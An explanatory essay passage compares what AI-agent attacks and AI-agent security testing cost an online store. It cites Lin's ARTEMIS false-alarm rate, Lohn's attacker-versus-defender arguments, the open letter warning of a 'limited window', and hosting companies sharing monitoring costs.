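Twelve attempts on the same store would cost an attacker $54 to $132, including servers, screening and supervision, so the store pays about 20 to 45 times as much. Tokens are only 2% of the store's bill, so cheaper models will hardly reduce it. Some of the checking involves false alarms, which made up 18% of the ARTEMIS agent's reports in Lin and colleagues' study.

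The tests may still be a good investment. If repairs lowered the success rate from 10% to 2%, and the store faced five independent attempts a year, the $2,460 would pay for itself as long as a breach cost the store more than about $7,900. At 2025 prices, $2,460 would not buy one professional test.

Defenders have other advantages. A store can give its own agent the source code and a working login, which an outsider would have to guess at or steal, and the agent has no need to hide. Repairing a flaw also protects against every later attacker who would have used it. Lohn adds that defenders can observe their own networks, and that attackers need time and have to get through every layer of defence. The experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security measures can largely control the threat from AI agents.

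These advantages help only if someone has time to use them. An attacker needs just one flaw and can choose when to strike, while a store must fix its flaws without breaking its checkout. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to prepare. Companies that sell AI may gain business from such a warning, but it is consistent with the difference in costs. At $60 an hour, keeping one person on watch day and night would cost about $526,000 a year, which a large retailer can afford but a small shop cannot.

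Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and found no single answer to which side AI will help more. Comparing what the two sides spend does not answer the question either. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, and a store can reasonably spend far more than its attacker if it has more to lose.

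Small shops can narrow the gap by sharing the cost. If a hosting company paid for that round-the-clock monitoring for 10,000 stores, each store's share would be about $53 a year, and a single fix to the shared software would protect them all. A shop that runs its own server or relies on custom code would benefit much less, because someone would still have to find and fix the flaws unique to that shop.
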